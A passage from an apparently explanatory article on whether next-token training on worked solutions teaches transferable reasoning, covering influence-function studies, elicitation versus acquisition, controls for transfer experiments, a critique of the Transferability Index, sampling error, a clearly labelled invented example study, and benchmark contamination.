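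and it settles at *c*/(*c* + ε). With ε at 1% and no correction, it falls to zero. If *c* is 9%, it settles at 90%, however long the calculation runs. Dziri and colleagues assumed that *c* was much smaller than ε, because in their tasks a wrong intermediate value would lead to the right answer only by luck. A model that checks its work and goes back has a much larger *c*. Next-token training can teach this only if the text contains examples of checking, which polished textbook solutions mostly omit. An outside program can also do the checking, and with several attempts at a problem, the most common answer is often more reliable than any single one.

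Compounding error limits models that can't recover from mistakes, but it doesn't show that next-token training failed to teach the skill. Bachmann and Nagarajan make the same distinction. Their network went wrong at the first node, before errors could accumulate.

### The objective and the models

Researchers can blame the objective for a failure only if they change the objective and leave everything else alone. Huang and colleagues nearly did this on the star graph. When they changed how many tokens the network had to predict, accuracy rose from 50% to 100%. But reversing the path also solves the problem without changing next-token prediction. The failure therefore comes from combining this objective with text that puts the hardest decision first.

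McCoy's and Dziri's results are weaker evidence about the objective. Both groups tested commercial models from 2023 that had been through more than next-token training, and neither compared them with a model trained on the same text with another objective. The next-token explanation is plausible, particularly for the cipher, where it predicted the pattern of errors in advance, but these experiments can't separate the effects of the objective from those of the data or the architecture.

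A large enough model might also overcome the weakness, though in one test scale added only a few steps of lookahead. *The Depth Ceiling* (Xu, Jettkant and Ruis, 2026) used star graphs but asked only for the first node, so the network couldn't use a shortcut to predict later nodes. A transformer with 1.6 million parameters, trained from scratch, learned to look ahead three steps but failed at four, the length of the paths in the drawing above. GPT-4o, which is vastly larger, reached five steps after fine-tuning, and GPT-5.4 reached seven with its reasoning switched off and a few examples in the prompt.

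Xu and colleagues kept the objective the same but added the missing steps of the backward search to the training text. Models trained on this text solved graphs of 20 steps after only 20 training updates. For specialised text, it therefore matters how much of the author's search the worked solutions include, as well as whether their final steps are correct.

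## The view that it teaches reusable procedures under some conditions

Some researchers take a position between these two. They think worked solutions teach procedures, so that a model trained on enough sharing problems learns to find the total, convert the unit and divide, and can then do so with numbers it has never seen. Whether a procedure carries over depends on what the text shows, how long the model trains on it and what the model could already do.

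There is some evidence for each condition. Xu's group made long star graphs learnable by writing out the missing search steps, and Kopiczko's group got better results on new problems by repeating the data. On prior ability, Yu, Guo and colleagues (2026) report in their survey, *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models*, that weak models struggle to learn from long chains of thought. They list long solutions, sufficient training, good data and a strong base model as conditions for generalisation, based partly on experiments by Ren and colleagues.

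### How to estimate a document's influence

The best-known evidence for this view comes from *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Ruis, Mozes and colleagues, 2024), which examined which pretraining documents a model relies on when it solves a problem. If the model retrieves answers, a few documents containing the answer or its steps should matter a lot for that problem and little for others. If it applies a procedure, many documents that show the procedure should each matter a little for every problem of that type.

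The direct test would be to delete one document, pretrain the model again and see how the probability of its answer changes. Doing this for millions of documents is impossible, so the researchers used an *influence function*, which estimates the change from the finished model:

1. Calculate how a small change in each parameter would affect the log-probability of the model's answer. The resulting list of numbers is the answer's gradient.
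2. Do the same for the document. Its gradient shows which way training on the document pushes each parameter.
3. Reduce the push on parameters that the rest of the training data holds firmly in place.
4. Multiply the two lists entry by entry and add up the products. A positive total means that the document made the answer more probable.

In symbols, with *g* for the two gradients,

$$\text{influence} = g_{\text{answer}}^{\top}\,H^{-1}\,g_{\text{document}}$$

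The Hessian, *H*, describes how sharply the training loss curves as the parameters move. Suppose a model has two parameters, and a document pushes the first up by 2 and the second up by 1. Raising the first parameter by one unit adds 3 to the answer's log-probability, and raising the second by one unit subtracts 1. Without step 3, the influence is 2 × 3 − 1 × 1 = 5. But if the curvature is 10 for the first parameter and 1 for the second, the first moves by only 2 / 10 = 0.2 and the second still moves by 1. The influence is then 0.2 × 3 − 1 × 1 = −0.4, which means the document slightly lowers the answer's log-probability.

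For a model with billions of parameters, *H* is far too large to compute. Ruis and colleagues used an approximation called EK-FAC, which treats the network's layers as independent and leaves out attention. To check it, they fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on 8,000 examples from DROP, a reading test that involves some arithmetic. Accuracy was 38% when they trained without the 2,000 most influential examples and 57% when they removed 2,000 at random. The scores therefore identify examples that affect accuracy, at least in fine-tuning. The same check on pretraining would have taken too much compute.

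### Facts and procedures

Ruis and colleagues studied two Cohere models, with 7 billion and 35 billion parameters, trained on the same data. They scored 5 million documents of 512 tokens each, about 2.5 billion tokens in total, sampled evenly across pretraining. Each model answered 40 factual questions, such as the height of the tallest mountain, and 40 reasoning questions. The smaller model did two-step arithmetic such as (7 − 4) × 7, the larger one solved equations such as 5*x* + 21 = 91, and both calculated the slope of a line through two points. For each model, the researchers chose types of problem that it solved at least 80% of the time.

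The 500 most influential documents contained the answer to 55% of the smaller model's factual questions and 30% of the larger model's. The most influential document for the mountain question was a trivia list that included the same question with its answer. For the reasoning questions, the researchers found the answer to only two of the smaller model's questions and none of the larger model's, even though they also counted answers whose steps were spread over several documents.

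Documents that showed the method ranked high instead. For the slope questions, these included a JavaScript function that divides the difference in *y* by the difference in *x*, and a school exercise with the same formula. Documents like these were in the top 100 for 16 of the 20 slope questions with the smaller model and for all 20 with the larger. A page of exercises on the order of operations was in the top ten for 11 of the 20 arithmetic questions, while the trivia list was in the top ten for only 4 of the 40 factual questions.

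The researchers also measured how closely the scores of all 5 million documents for one question correlated with their scores for another. For the smaller model, the average correlation was 0.32 between two slope questions and 0.06 between two factual ones. Similar wording might explain the higher correlation between slope questions, so the researchers added control questions that are worded like them but need no reasoning, such as "The slope of the line is -22. What is the slope of the line?" The scores for these controls had an average correlation of 0.05 with the scores for the real slope questions.

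Layout still accounts for part of the effect. Two slope solutions from the larger model that differed only in their numbers had a correlation of 0.89. Two from the smaller model with the same formula and answer but different line breaks had a correlation of 0.55. For the equations, only 34 of 190 pairs correlated more strongly than the best match with a different kind of question, and the researchers conclude that superficial similarities explain most of that correlation. For the larger model's slope questions, 138 of 190 pairs did. The evidence for a shared procedure is therefore strong for slopes but weak for equations.

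Individual documents usually mattered less for reasoning questions than for factual ones, as one would expect if the model draws on many sources to reason. But in the larger model, the top documents held a bigger share of the total influence for reasoning questions than for factual ones, which fits the account less well. Ruis and colleagues suggest that a model may have to see a fact many times to memorise it, which would spread the influence on factual questions over more documents.

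### Limits and later tests

The sample was a small part of the pretraining data, so it would have missed most of the documents if the models had retrieved their solutions from rare ones. Ruis and colleagues think such retrieval unlikely, because the high-ranking documents were clearly relevant and because small subtractions and multiplications are hardly rare. They also searched part of the sample for answers in documents that had not ranked high. They found answers to steps in 13 of the 20 arithmetic questions, but to only three steps across the slope and equation questions. For those two types, the absence of answers in the high-ranking documents is weak evidence against retrieval, since there were few answers to retrieve.

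The difference between reasoning and factual questions is also one of degree. The researchers found 43 documents that contained a step for one of the smaller model's reasoning questions, and 9 of them ranked in the top 0.02%. For factual questions, 35 of the 73 documents containing an answer ranked that high. The search covered the top ranks more thoroughly, which inflates both shares. But a random document has only a one in 5,000 chance of ranking that high, so the documents containing steps evidently had some influence too.

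All the problems were simple, and the correlations mostly disappeared between different types of reasoning question, so the experiment is evidence for near transfer at most.

The two models' scores for the same slope questions had an average correlation of only 0.03, although both had trained on the same data. Ruis and colleagues connect this with an earlier finding that larger models rely on more abstractly related text. The rankings may also be unstable. In *MathaMAGICal*, Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues (2026) used a different method, which follows a document's effect through the training steps. Their rankings of individual pieces of text had correlations of at most 0.09 between runs with different random seeds or training settings. Patterns for whole categories of text were more consistent across runs, so conclusions about kinds of documents are safer than conclusions about particular documents.

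Lee and colleagues also compared the predicted effects of removing data with the measured effects of removing it and retraining. The rank correlation was 0.86 or higher over stretches of 100 training steps, but about 0.2 over a full run, which is no better than chance. This result doesn't apply directly to EK-FAC, but it is a reason for caution about estimates that cover all of pretraining.

Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, object that the Cohere experiment didn't isolate the property of interest. A document about slopes might score high because of another feature common in such documents. They trained small models with and without the sentences that contained a given grammatical construction or fact, then tested whether influence functions could find those sentences. The top-ranked examples were relevant on average but didn't always contain the construction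 or fact. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) adds that such methods beat a keyword search on some benchmarks but not on others.

Deleting data and retraining avoids these problems and is practical for small models. Lee and colleagues trained a network of 152 million parameters from scratch, half on web text and half on synthetic arithmetic. The arithmetic included single operations and problems that multiply and then add, but none that add and then multiply. The network still solved all 200 test problems of the missing kind, such as "take 7, add 45, multiply by 3", so next-token training had taught it something it could apply in a new order.

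The researchers then went back to the point in training where the skill was just emerging and continued without one category of text. Without the worked examples, the network solved none of the 200 problems. When they removed the same amount of text at random, it solved 148. It solved 126 without isolated facts such as "88 × 2 = 176", and 139 without the same procedures written as code. The worked examples were also the only texts laid out like the test, so without them the network may have lacked the format rather than the procedure. That possibility weakens what otherwise looks like strong support for worked examples.

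Prior training also made a large difference. After the same short training on arithmetic, a smaller network gave 130 correct answers if it had been pretrained on code, but only 26 if it had been pretrained on web text. *Procedural Pretraining* (2026) reports a similar benefit from training first on the output of simple algorithms. In the Cohere models, code was overrepresented among the documents that most helped the reasoning answers, but equally overrepresented among those that most harmed them.

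Kou, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Which Data Attributes Stimulate Math and Code Reasoning?*, applied influence functions to fine-tuning, a stage Ruis and colleagues had left out. They estimated that mathematics and programming examples each helped with the other subject. Hard mathematics problems and easy programming tasks seemed the best mixture, so they changed the training set to match. Accuracy rose from 10% to 20% on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, and from 33.8% to 35.3% on a programming test. AIME 2024 had only 30 problems, so the first gain is three more correct answers. Because the retraining changed the mathematics and programming data at the same time, the paper's main evidence for transfer between the subjects is the influence scores.

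### Does fine-tuning only bring skills out?

In one variant of this view, models learn their procedures in pretraining and fine-tuning mainly elicits them. Ruis and colleagues rely on it to justify leaving out the fine-tuning data. The main argument is that fine-tuning can work with very little text. Kou and colleagues point to LIMO, a dataset of a few hundred examples that was enough to elicit complex mathematical reasoning. Yu and colleagues describe a more extreme experiment by Yang and others, in which ten worked solutions with corrupted content substantially improved reasoning.

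Corrupted solutions are a poor way to learn correct mathematics, so the model had presumably learned most of the mathematics already. They can still teach it a form to follow, such as writing out steps, checking them and trying again. Yu and colleagues cite another experiment in which disrupting the structure of the solutions did more harm than corrupting their content.

Learning a form of reasoning can still improve a model, because a model that learns to check its work can recover from errors that would otherwise make its answer wrong. This counts as elicitation only if the base model already checked its work sometimes.

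There is also evidence that fine-tuning can add abilities. Yu and colleagues cite experiments in which it enlarged the set of problems that a model solves at least once in many attempts. If the base model couldn't have solved the new problems in a reasonable number of attempts, this counts as acquisition under Li and Liu's definition. In other experiments, models trained on worked solutions combined simple skills to solve more complex problems. But models trained only on the shortest correct solutions, which contain no backtracking, didn't learn to backtrack, while models trained with reinforcement learning did. The first result fits the view that a model learns the procedures shown in its training text.

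Even if the elicitation thesis is right, next-token prediction could still teach transferable reasoning during pretraining, which uses the same objective on text that includes exercises, forum answers and code. But the thesis changes how to interpret a fine-tuning experiment. When a base model improves after training on a thousand worked solutions, those solutions may have taught it very little, and they might not help a model with different pretraining.

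### Where the three views disagree

The table compares each view's predictions on five points. These predictions follow from the strong forms of the arguments, and many of the researchers would accept only weaker versions.

| Point | Good prediction requires the skill | The objective rewards substitutes | Text teaches procedures under some conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unseen problems of the same kind | Accuracy rises as the loss falls, even without similar problems in the training text | Accuracy depends on close matches in the training text and drops when researchers remove them | Accuracy depends on examples of the same procedure, whatever their numbers |
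| Changed methods, such as working backwards from Beth's cookies | Accuracy mostly holds | Accuracy collapses, because the model repeats the familiar steps | Accuracy holds if the text showed the new method or its parts |
| Other domains | Broad gains that grow as prediction improves | Almost no gains beyond shared wording and format | Gains where the other domain uses the same procedures, as with code and mathematics |
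| Objective against data | Next-token prediction is enough, given sufficient text and a large enough network | A different objective does better on the same text | Better text, with more of the steps, helps more than a different objective |
| Internal mechanism | The network calculates the quantities that produced the text | The network uses lookup, copying and separate rules for familiar cases | The network reuses one mechanism for all problems of a type, but may have separate ones for other types |

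## How transfer is tested

The three views predict different scores on test problems that differ from the training text. To tell the views apart, researchers have to control how much the problems differ. They also have to separate the effect of the text's content from other effects of further training, such as learning to format answers in a certain way.

### From held-out problems to other subjects

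The most common test uses *held-out* problems, which come from the same collection as the training problems but are left out of training. Cobbe and colleagues, for example, held out about 1,000 GSM8K problems. A model that solves held-out problems can do more than reproduce solutions, provided its pretraining text contained no copies or reworded versions of them. But the training and held-out problems usually share a style, a length and a range of typical answers, so any shortcut that works on one set tends to work on the other.

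A reworded problem keeps the original's numbers and steps but changes the text around them. The problem about Omar's rolls is a reworded version of the one about Beth's cookies. If a model solves the original but not the reworded version, it probably relied on the wording. If it solves both, it did not rely on the original wording, but it might still have memorised that sharing problems with these numbers have the answer 6.

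Changing the numbers in a problem, for example from four batches to six, prevents a model from getting the right answer by remembering the old one. The new numbers should be about as easy to calculate with as the old ones, because otherwise a drop in accuracy may only mean that the model is bad at multiplying large numbers.

A model with one fixed recipe (multiply, convert the dozens, divide) passes all of these tests. It fails when the problem needs a different method, as when Beth has to work backwards from nine cookies each. A correct answer to that problem still doesn't show that the model worked out the new method itself, since the training text may contain many problems like it. Researchers can check this only if they know what is in the text.

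Longer problems and new combinations of steps test whether a model can assemble a plan it has never seen in full. Lee's small network passed such a test when it added and then multiplied, after training only on the reverse order. Passing rules out the possibility that the model relies only on memorised complete plans. Failure is harder to interpret because errors accumulate. A model that gets 98% of its steps right and never corrects a mistake will solve 94% of three-step problems but only 67% of twenty-step problems. Only a larger drop than this suggests a problem with length itself.

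Tests in another subject range from rationing water, which takes the same steps as Beth's problem, to logic puzzles with no numbers. If the content of the training text caused a gain on these tests, the skill can't be tied to that text's topics and vocabulary. But the gain could have many other causes. A model can fail every problem that needs a new method and still improve on a logic test, for instance because it now puts its answers where the grading program checks for them. Passing a harder test therefore doesn't imply that the model would pass all the easier ones.

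### What to compare the trained model with

Comparing a model's scores before and after it trains on the domain text shows the total change but not its cause, because any further training can change a model. Researchers therefore also need a copy of the original model that trains on an equal amount of other text with the same settings. When pretraining from scratch, they train two models on the same number of tokens, replacing the domain text with other text in one of them.

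If a stronger model wrote the worked solutions in an experiment, it should write the comparison text too. Otherwise the comparison will mix up the effect of mathematics with the effect of an unfamiliar author. In *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models*, de la Fuente and Conmy (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3-32B, an open model, on about 10,000 answers by Claude Opus that all took the same philosophical outlook, mixed with 2,956 answers to unrelated everyday prompts. Qwen3-32B scored 71.7% on GPQA, the test of graduate-level science, when it had written the everyday answers itself, and 38.9% when Claude Sonnet had answered the same prompts. This was a single run of each version, but the gap is large.

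A *format-only* control copies the layout of the domain text without its reasoning. The same researchers showed why this control is needed by fine-tuning Qwen3-4B on 150 easy mathematics problems whose solutions put the final answer in a box, with the typesetting command `\boxed{}`. They then asked the model about other things, such as gifts, food and technical problems, and it boxed 10.3% of its answers. It boxed 94.5% when every training solution began with the sentence "I always put my final answer in \boxed{}".

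A formatting habit can spread from mathematics to unrelated subjects, though here the examples alone spread it very little. In a third version, the solutions began with "This is one question from a larger set of problems," and the model boxed 62.5% of its answers, even though that sentence has nothing to do with boxes. With another neutral opening, it boxed 44.5%. De la Fuente and Conmy have no explanation for this. If a grading program accepts only boxed answers, a habit like this will raise the score in every subject. Because small details of the text can determine how far the habit spreads, a format-only control should match the domain text down to its opening sentences.

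Researchers should also test several checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved at different points in training. *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* reports that scores in other domains first fell during fine-tuning on long solutions, then recovered and rose above their starting level. An experiment that stopped early would have recorded only the drop. Testing twenty checkpoints and reporting the best can overstate transfer, because the highest score may be partly luck. Researchers can avoid this by choosing the checkpoint on a separate set of problems.

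The timing of the tests can affect the results. In one comparison, de la Fuente and Conmy found a gap of 8.3 percentage points between how often two models misbehaved, but it shrank to 0.2 when they tested both models in the same session.

### Low scores that hide an ability

Grading programs usually look for the answer in a fixed place, such as a letter after the word "Answer". A base model has not been trained to follow instructions about where to put its answer. It may give the right answer in the wrong place, or go on to write another question, and the program counts both as errors.

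Suppose a model picks the right option on 70% of the questions in a multiple-choice test, both before and after it trains on worked solutions. Before training, the scoring program can read 15% of its replies, so the score is 0.15 × 70 = 10.5. After training, the program can read 98% of them, and the score is 68.6. The gain of 58 points comes entirely from elicitation. If the program could read 36% of the replies before training, the score would be about 25, the expected score from guessing among four options. A score near chance therefore doesn't show that a base model lacks the ability.

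Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, tested the open base model Qwen3-14B-Base on ACPBench, a set of multiple-choice questions about planning. It scored 10.7, which is less than guessing would score on a test with up to nine options per question. After fine-tuning on long mathematics solutions, it scored 68.6. Every other tuned version scored at least 64.3, whether the training was supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or the developer's own general-purpose tuning. Since such different kinds of training all produced the jump, the models more likely learned to follow the answer format than to plan. Counting unreadable replies could confirm this.

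Researchers can test a base model fairly by putting a few solved examples in the prompt so that it copies their layout, or by checking which option it gives the highest probability instead of scoring a written reply. At the least, they can report the share of readable replies next to every score.

Training can also lower a model's score by making readable answers rarer, which looks like forgetting. When de la Fuente and Conmy trained all the parameters of Qwen3-32B on Claude Opus's answers alone, its GPQA score fell from about 70% to 50.5%, and the share of questions on which it reached a final answer fell from 98% to about 71%. The missing answers explain only part of the drop, because the original model was more accurate on the questions that the trained model did answer. The trained model got about 71% of those questions right (50.5 / 0.71), but it tended to leave the hard questions unanswered,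 so a fair comparison has to use the same questions for both models.

### The Transferability Index

Huan and colleagues wanted a single number for how much of a gain in mathematics carries over to other subjects. They used it to compare SFT with RL and concluded that RL transfers better, a difference that the 2026 conference version of *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* attributes to on-policy data. Their *Transferability Index* (TI) starts from the relative gain *r* on each test:

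$$r=\frac{\text{new score}-\text{base score}}{\text{base score}},\qquad \mathrm{TI}=100\times\frac{\text{mean } r \text{ on the other tests}}{\text{mean } r \text{ on the mathematics tests}}$$

An index of 100 means that the model improved as much elsewhere as in mathematics, relative to its starting scores. A negative index means that it got worse elsewhere while improving in mathematics. The table gives the scores from the July 2025 version of the paper for the four tests of reasoning outside mathematics, and the relative gains calculated from them.

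| Test | Base model | SFT on long solutions | RL | *r* for SFT | *r* for RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA (science) | 42.6 | 55.9 | 57.7 | 0.31 | 0.35 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 29.7 | 21.9 | 40.6 | −0.26 | 0.37 |
| ACPBench (planning) | 10.7 | 68.6 | 65.4 | 5.41 | 5.11 |
| HeadQA (healthcare exams) | 37.6 | 34.8 | 40.2 | −0.07 | 0.07 |
| Mean of all four | | | | 1.35 | 1.48 |
| Mean without ACPBench | | | | −0.01 | 0.26 |

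On the four mathematics tests, the mean relative gain was 1.57 for SFT and 1.76 for RL. The formula therefore gives an index of about 86 for SFT and 84 for RL, but that version of the paper prints 68.6 and 79.6. The 68.6 is also the SFT model's score on ACPBench, so it may be a copying error. The other four indices in the same comparison match the formula, apart from rounding.

The correction reverses the order of the two models, but neither order means much, because ACPBench dominates both indices. The SFT model gained about four times as many points on ACPBench as on GPQA, yet ACPBench counts 17 times as much in the index because the base model's score on it was so low. Without ACPBench, the index is about 0 for SFT and 15 for RL. The average gain on the remaining three tests was 0.9 percentage points for SFT and 9.5 for RL. RL did better on both measures, mostly because of the programming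 test.

The denominator can also distort the index. Another model in the experiment, trained on shorter solutions written without long deliberation, has the highest index of the three (741.5), although it scored lower than the RL model on three of the four tests. Its mean relative gain in mathematics was only 0.18, and dividing by such a small number inflated the index. If a base model scores zero on a test, as Llama-3.1-8B did on two of the mathematics tests, the index is undefined.

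Huan and colleagues also calculated the index for four tests that need little reasoning, such as following instructions and answering questions about a conversation. The index was −41.2 for SFT and 29.3 for RL. Most of the RL model's figure comes from CoQA, where its score rose from 10.0 to 28.2. Without CoQA, the index drops to about 5. The SFT model's decline doesn't depend so heavily on one test. But its score on HaluEval, where the model has to tell true statements from invented ones, fell from 35.7 to 2.3. Random guessing should score far higher, so unreadable or unfinished answers probably account for part of the decline. It is therefore safer to look at the score on each test than at the index.

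### Sampling error

A test is a sample of the problems that someone could have asked. If a model would solve a share *p* of all such problems, its score on *n* of them has a standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

At 50% accuracy, the standard error is 9 percentage points on one year's AIME competition, which has 30 problems, and 3 points on MATH-Perturb, a set of 279 altered competition problems. The usual 95% range is about two standard errors either way, so a model with a true accuracy of 50% could easily score anywhere from 32% to 68% on AIME.

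The difference between two models' scores carries the uncertainty of both. If the errors are independent, a difference of 3 points is twice its standard error only when the test has about 2,200 problems. Researchers need fewer problems if they give both models the same ones and compare the results problem by problem, because this removes the effect of a test that happened to be easy. Letting the model try each problem several times also helps a little. Huan's group averaged ten attempts at each AIME problem, which reduces the effect of luck in individual attempts but not in the choice of the 30 problems.

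Relative gains magnify the noise. AIME 2024 and AIME 2025 account for 95% of the SFT model's summed relative gain in mathematics, so nearly all of the denominator of its index depends on 60 problems. On AIME 2025, the base model scored 9.3 and the SFT model 37.0, a relative gain of 2.98. If the base model had scored five points higher, which is about one standard error, the relative gain would have been 1.59.

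Sampling error also leaves out differences between training runs. Two models trained on the same text can differ because the text came in a different order or because their starting weights were set to different random values. Testing one model on more problems can't measure this variation, so researchers have to repeat the training.

### A small study with invented numbers

Suppose a team wants to know whether training a model on worked mathematics solutions improves its reasoning about seating puzzles. Each puzzle gives clues about seven people in a row ("Ana sits somewhere to the left of Ben") and asks for the full order. There are 5,040 possible orders, so a random guess is almost never right. None of the puzzles involves arithmetic. The results below are invented.

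The team makes three copies of one base model and trains each on 100 million tokens, with the same settings and number of updates. A single larger model writes all the text. The general copy trains on ordinary essays. The format copy trains on the same essays recast as a question, numbered steps and a marked answer, but each step only repeats a sentence from the essay. The maths copy trains on worked solutions in the same layout. Before training, the team searches all three texts for seating puzzles and removes them.

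Then the team tests all the models in one session, with the same limit on the length of a reply. There are 1,000 problems of each type:

| Model | Familiar method, new numbers | Changed method | Seating puzzles | Readable replies to puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 20% | 12% | 31% | 60% |
| General copy | 21% | 12% | 33% | 63% |
| Format copy | 34% | 20% | 50% | 97% |
| Maths copy | 62% | 38% | 58% | 98% |

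A team without controls would report that mathematics had raised the puzzle score by 27 points, from 31 to 58. The controls divide this gain into three parts. Further training on any text added 2 points (33 − 31), and the layout added 17 (50 − 33). The remaining 8 points (58 − 50) are the effect of the mathematical content:

$$\text{transfer} = (58-31)-(50-31) = 58-50 = 8$$

The same subtraction gives 28 points for new numbers and 18 for the changed method. The effect of the content shrinks but doesn't disappear as the problems become less like the text. The 8 points include any general habit of deriving one result from another, because the format copy's text contained no such derivations.

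To see whether 8 points could be luck, the team compares the two copies puzzle by puzzle. Both solved 390 puzzles, only the maths copy solved another 190, and only the format copy solved another 110. The difference is 80 puzzles, and its standard error is

$$\sqrt{190+110-\frac{80^2}{1000}}\approx 17$$

or 1.7 percentage points. That puts the effect between about 4.6 and 11.4 points. With only 30 puzzles, the standard error would have been about 10 points, and the team could not have told this effect from zero.

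The team also repeats the training twice with new random seeds and gets differences of 6 and 10 points. If they had been −4 and 20, the average would still be 8, but it would be unreliable. At checkpoints from the first run, the difference is −3 points after a tenth of the training, 2 after a quarter and 6 after half. Stopping at the first checkpoint would have led the team to conclude that mathematics does harm.

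The team still has to determine whether the maths copy acquired something or only became better at using what the base model had. It gives the base model 100 attempts at each of the 190 puzzles that only the maths copy solved, with a few examples of the answer format in the prompt. Random guessing would solve about 2% of the puzzles this way. The team chose puzzles with so many possible answers because guessing would solve practically all of them on a four-option test. The base model solves 150 of the 190 at least once. By Li and Liu's definition, with a limit of 100 attempts, the improvement on those 150 is elicitation. The improvement on the other 40 may be acquisition, though the base model might solve some of them with a thousand attempts.

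## Whether the gains come from problems already seen

In the invented study of seating puzzles, the team searched its training text for similar puzzles and removed them. This is much harder with real training text. A pretraining corpus can have trillions of tokens, and it may contain a test problem with the names changed, in another language or as part of a harder problem. So a problem that the developers held out may still not be new to the model.

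### Looking for copies

In 2022, *Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models* reported three checks on Minerva, a model with continued pretraining on mathematical text. In one, the researchers used MATH, a set of middle-school and high-school problems. They picked the 100 problems on which the model's repeated attempts agreed most strongly on the right answer, since memorised problems should be among these. They then searched the mathematical web pages in the training data for passages that shared word sequences with these problems, and read the 250 closest matches. Many came from homework sites, but none contained any of the 100 problems.

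Next they took twenty problems Minerva had solved, reworded them or changed the numbers, and found no clear sign that it did better on the originals. Finally, they compared Minerva's correct solutions with the official ones. For 160 of the 5,000 test problems, at least one of 256 attempts was nearly identical to the official solution. Most of these solutions were short, and discarding the near-copies hardly changed the score.

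These checks make it unlikely that Minerva mostly copied. But twenty problems are too few to rule out a moderate effect, and a search for shared words would miss a problem like the one about Omar's rolls.

Another approach is to write a new version of the test. Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) did this for GSM8K in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*. Human writers, working without language models, produced 1,205 new problems, called GSM1k, with about the same number of steps and size of answers as the originals. Other people who tried to pick the one new problem out of five succeeded 21.8% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. In fifteen minutes, people solved an average of 4.4 new problems or 4.1 old ones, so GSM1k was, if anything, slightly easier.

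The models with the largest drops scored 8 points lower on the new GSM1k problems. Each test has over a thousand problems, so the standard error of such a difference is about 2 points, and chance is unlikely to explain the drop. Models in the Phi and Mistral families did worse on GSM1k at almost every size. The leading models of the time, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, lost little or nothing.

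Even the models with large gaps could solve new problems. Phi-2 lost 6 points but still solved more than half of GSM1k, about the same share as Llama 2 70B, which has over 25 times as many parameters.

If leaked copies of GSM8K caused the gaps, the models that give its text the highest probability should have the largest gaps. Zhang and colleagues found only a loose relationship, though they report 0.36 as both the correlation and its square, which can't both be right. Llemma, whose public training data contained a few GSM8K problems, had almost no gap. Zhang and colleagues suspect that some developers collected training problems that resembled the benchmark, or chose checkpoints by their benchmark scores. *Excess Separability* (2026) points out that GSM1k might also be harder than GSM8K in some way that nobody matched between the two.

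A new test in the style of an old one can't detect training on similar problems. A model trained on thousands of problems that closely resemble GSM8K's will do well on both GSM8K and GSM1k, with no gap between its scores, because GSM1k was written to imitate GSM8K.

### The search of Olmo 3's training data

In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) looked for such problems in the training data of Olmo 3, which they chose because its data are public. They call training on semantic duplicates *soft contamination*. They searched all of the post-training data and 1% of the pretraining data, about 260 gigabytes of text.

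An embedding model turned each text into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar content had similar lists. For each test problem, the researchers took up to 100 candidates per dataset from the 0.1% of training texts with the closest lists. A language model judged whether each candidate was a semantic duplicate of the problem, and a stronger model rechecked the ones it judged to be duplicates.

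The search found duplicates of every problem in MBPP, a set of short Python tasks for beginners. It also found duplicates of 75.9% of the problems in a test set from Codeforces, a site for programming competitions.

Standard filters catch very few semantic duplicates. The best single method, which looks for shared strings of 50 characters, removed 6.5% of the Codeforces duplicates. All the methods together removed 10.9% of the Codeforces duplicates and 0.6% of the MBPP duplicates. Olmo 3's developers had already filtered part of this text, so the duplicates that were easiest to catch were probably gone before the search began. But other developers use similar filters, so their training data probably contain many semantic duplicates too.

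The researchers regard their counts as lower bounds, because they searched only a sample of the pretraining data and the judge missed some duplicates. But the counts could also be too high. If a judge wrongly accepted 1% of unrelated texts, checking 100 texts per problem would produce at least one false duplicate for 63% of problems. Such errors hardly affect the MBPP figure, since about 40% of the sampled candidates were duplicates. The Codeforces figure is less secure, because each problem had only a few duplicates.

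What counts as a duplicate matters even more. One MBPP problem asks for the largest difference between the number of 0s and the number of 1s in any stretch of a binary string. The search matched it with a training problem that asks for the largest sum of any stretch of a list of integers. The same algorithm solves both, but only if the solver notices that each 0 can count as +1 and each 1 as −1. One could call this contamination, or say that the text taught a procedure the model still has to apply. In 63% of the Codeforces pairs and 43% of the MBPP pairs, the two problems shared only the algorithm.

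### Training on half a benchmark

To find out whether duplicates raise scores, Spiesberger and colleagues split three benchmarks in half. They fine-tuned Olmo 3 on duplicates of one half, with step-by-step solutions written by Claude Opus 4.5, and then tested it on both halves and on a related benchmark. They used only the 250 murder mysteries from MuSR, a set of reasoning problems in story form. A program generated each mystery, a long story with two suspects, from a tree of facts. The semantic duplicates were new stories built on the same trees. ZebraLogic consists of logic grid puzzles.

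| Benchmark and score before training | Training text | Seen half | Unseen half | Related benchmark, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuSR, 66.0 | Exact copies | 87.9 | 87.3 | 28.3, 27.7 |
| MuSR, 66.0 | New stories | 85.8 | 86.2 | 28.3, 29.3 |
| ZebraLogic, 36.9 | Exact copies | 48.4 | 43.4 | 50.1, 49.5 |
| ZebraLogic, 36.9 | Reworded puzzles | 39.2 | 36.2 | 50.1, 49.3 |
| MBPP, 46.4 | Exact copies | 63.0 | 48.8 | 55.3, 49.2 |
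| MBPP, 46.4 | New Python solutions | 55.1 | 53.6 | 55.3, 67.0 |

On MuSR, accuracy rose by about 20 points both on the half of the mysteries included in the training text and on the half left out. Rote memory can't explain the gain on the second half. A general improvement in reasoning should also have raised the score on TrueDetective, another set of detective stories, but that score barely moved. Spiesberger and colleagues call this pattern *shallow generalisation*, meaning that the gain extends to new problems from the same benchmark but not to related benchmarks.

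MuSR's program builds every mystery from facts about means, motive and opportunity. A model that has learned to look for these can solve mysteries it has never seen, but this may not help much with stories by human writers. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) compares such a narrow skill to muscle memory. After three problems of one type, solving a fourth may still take reasoning, but after 10,000, the next may only require completing a familiar pattern.

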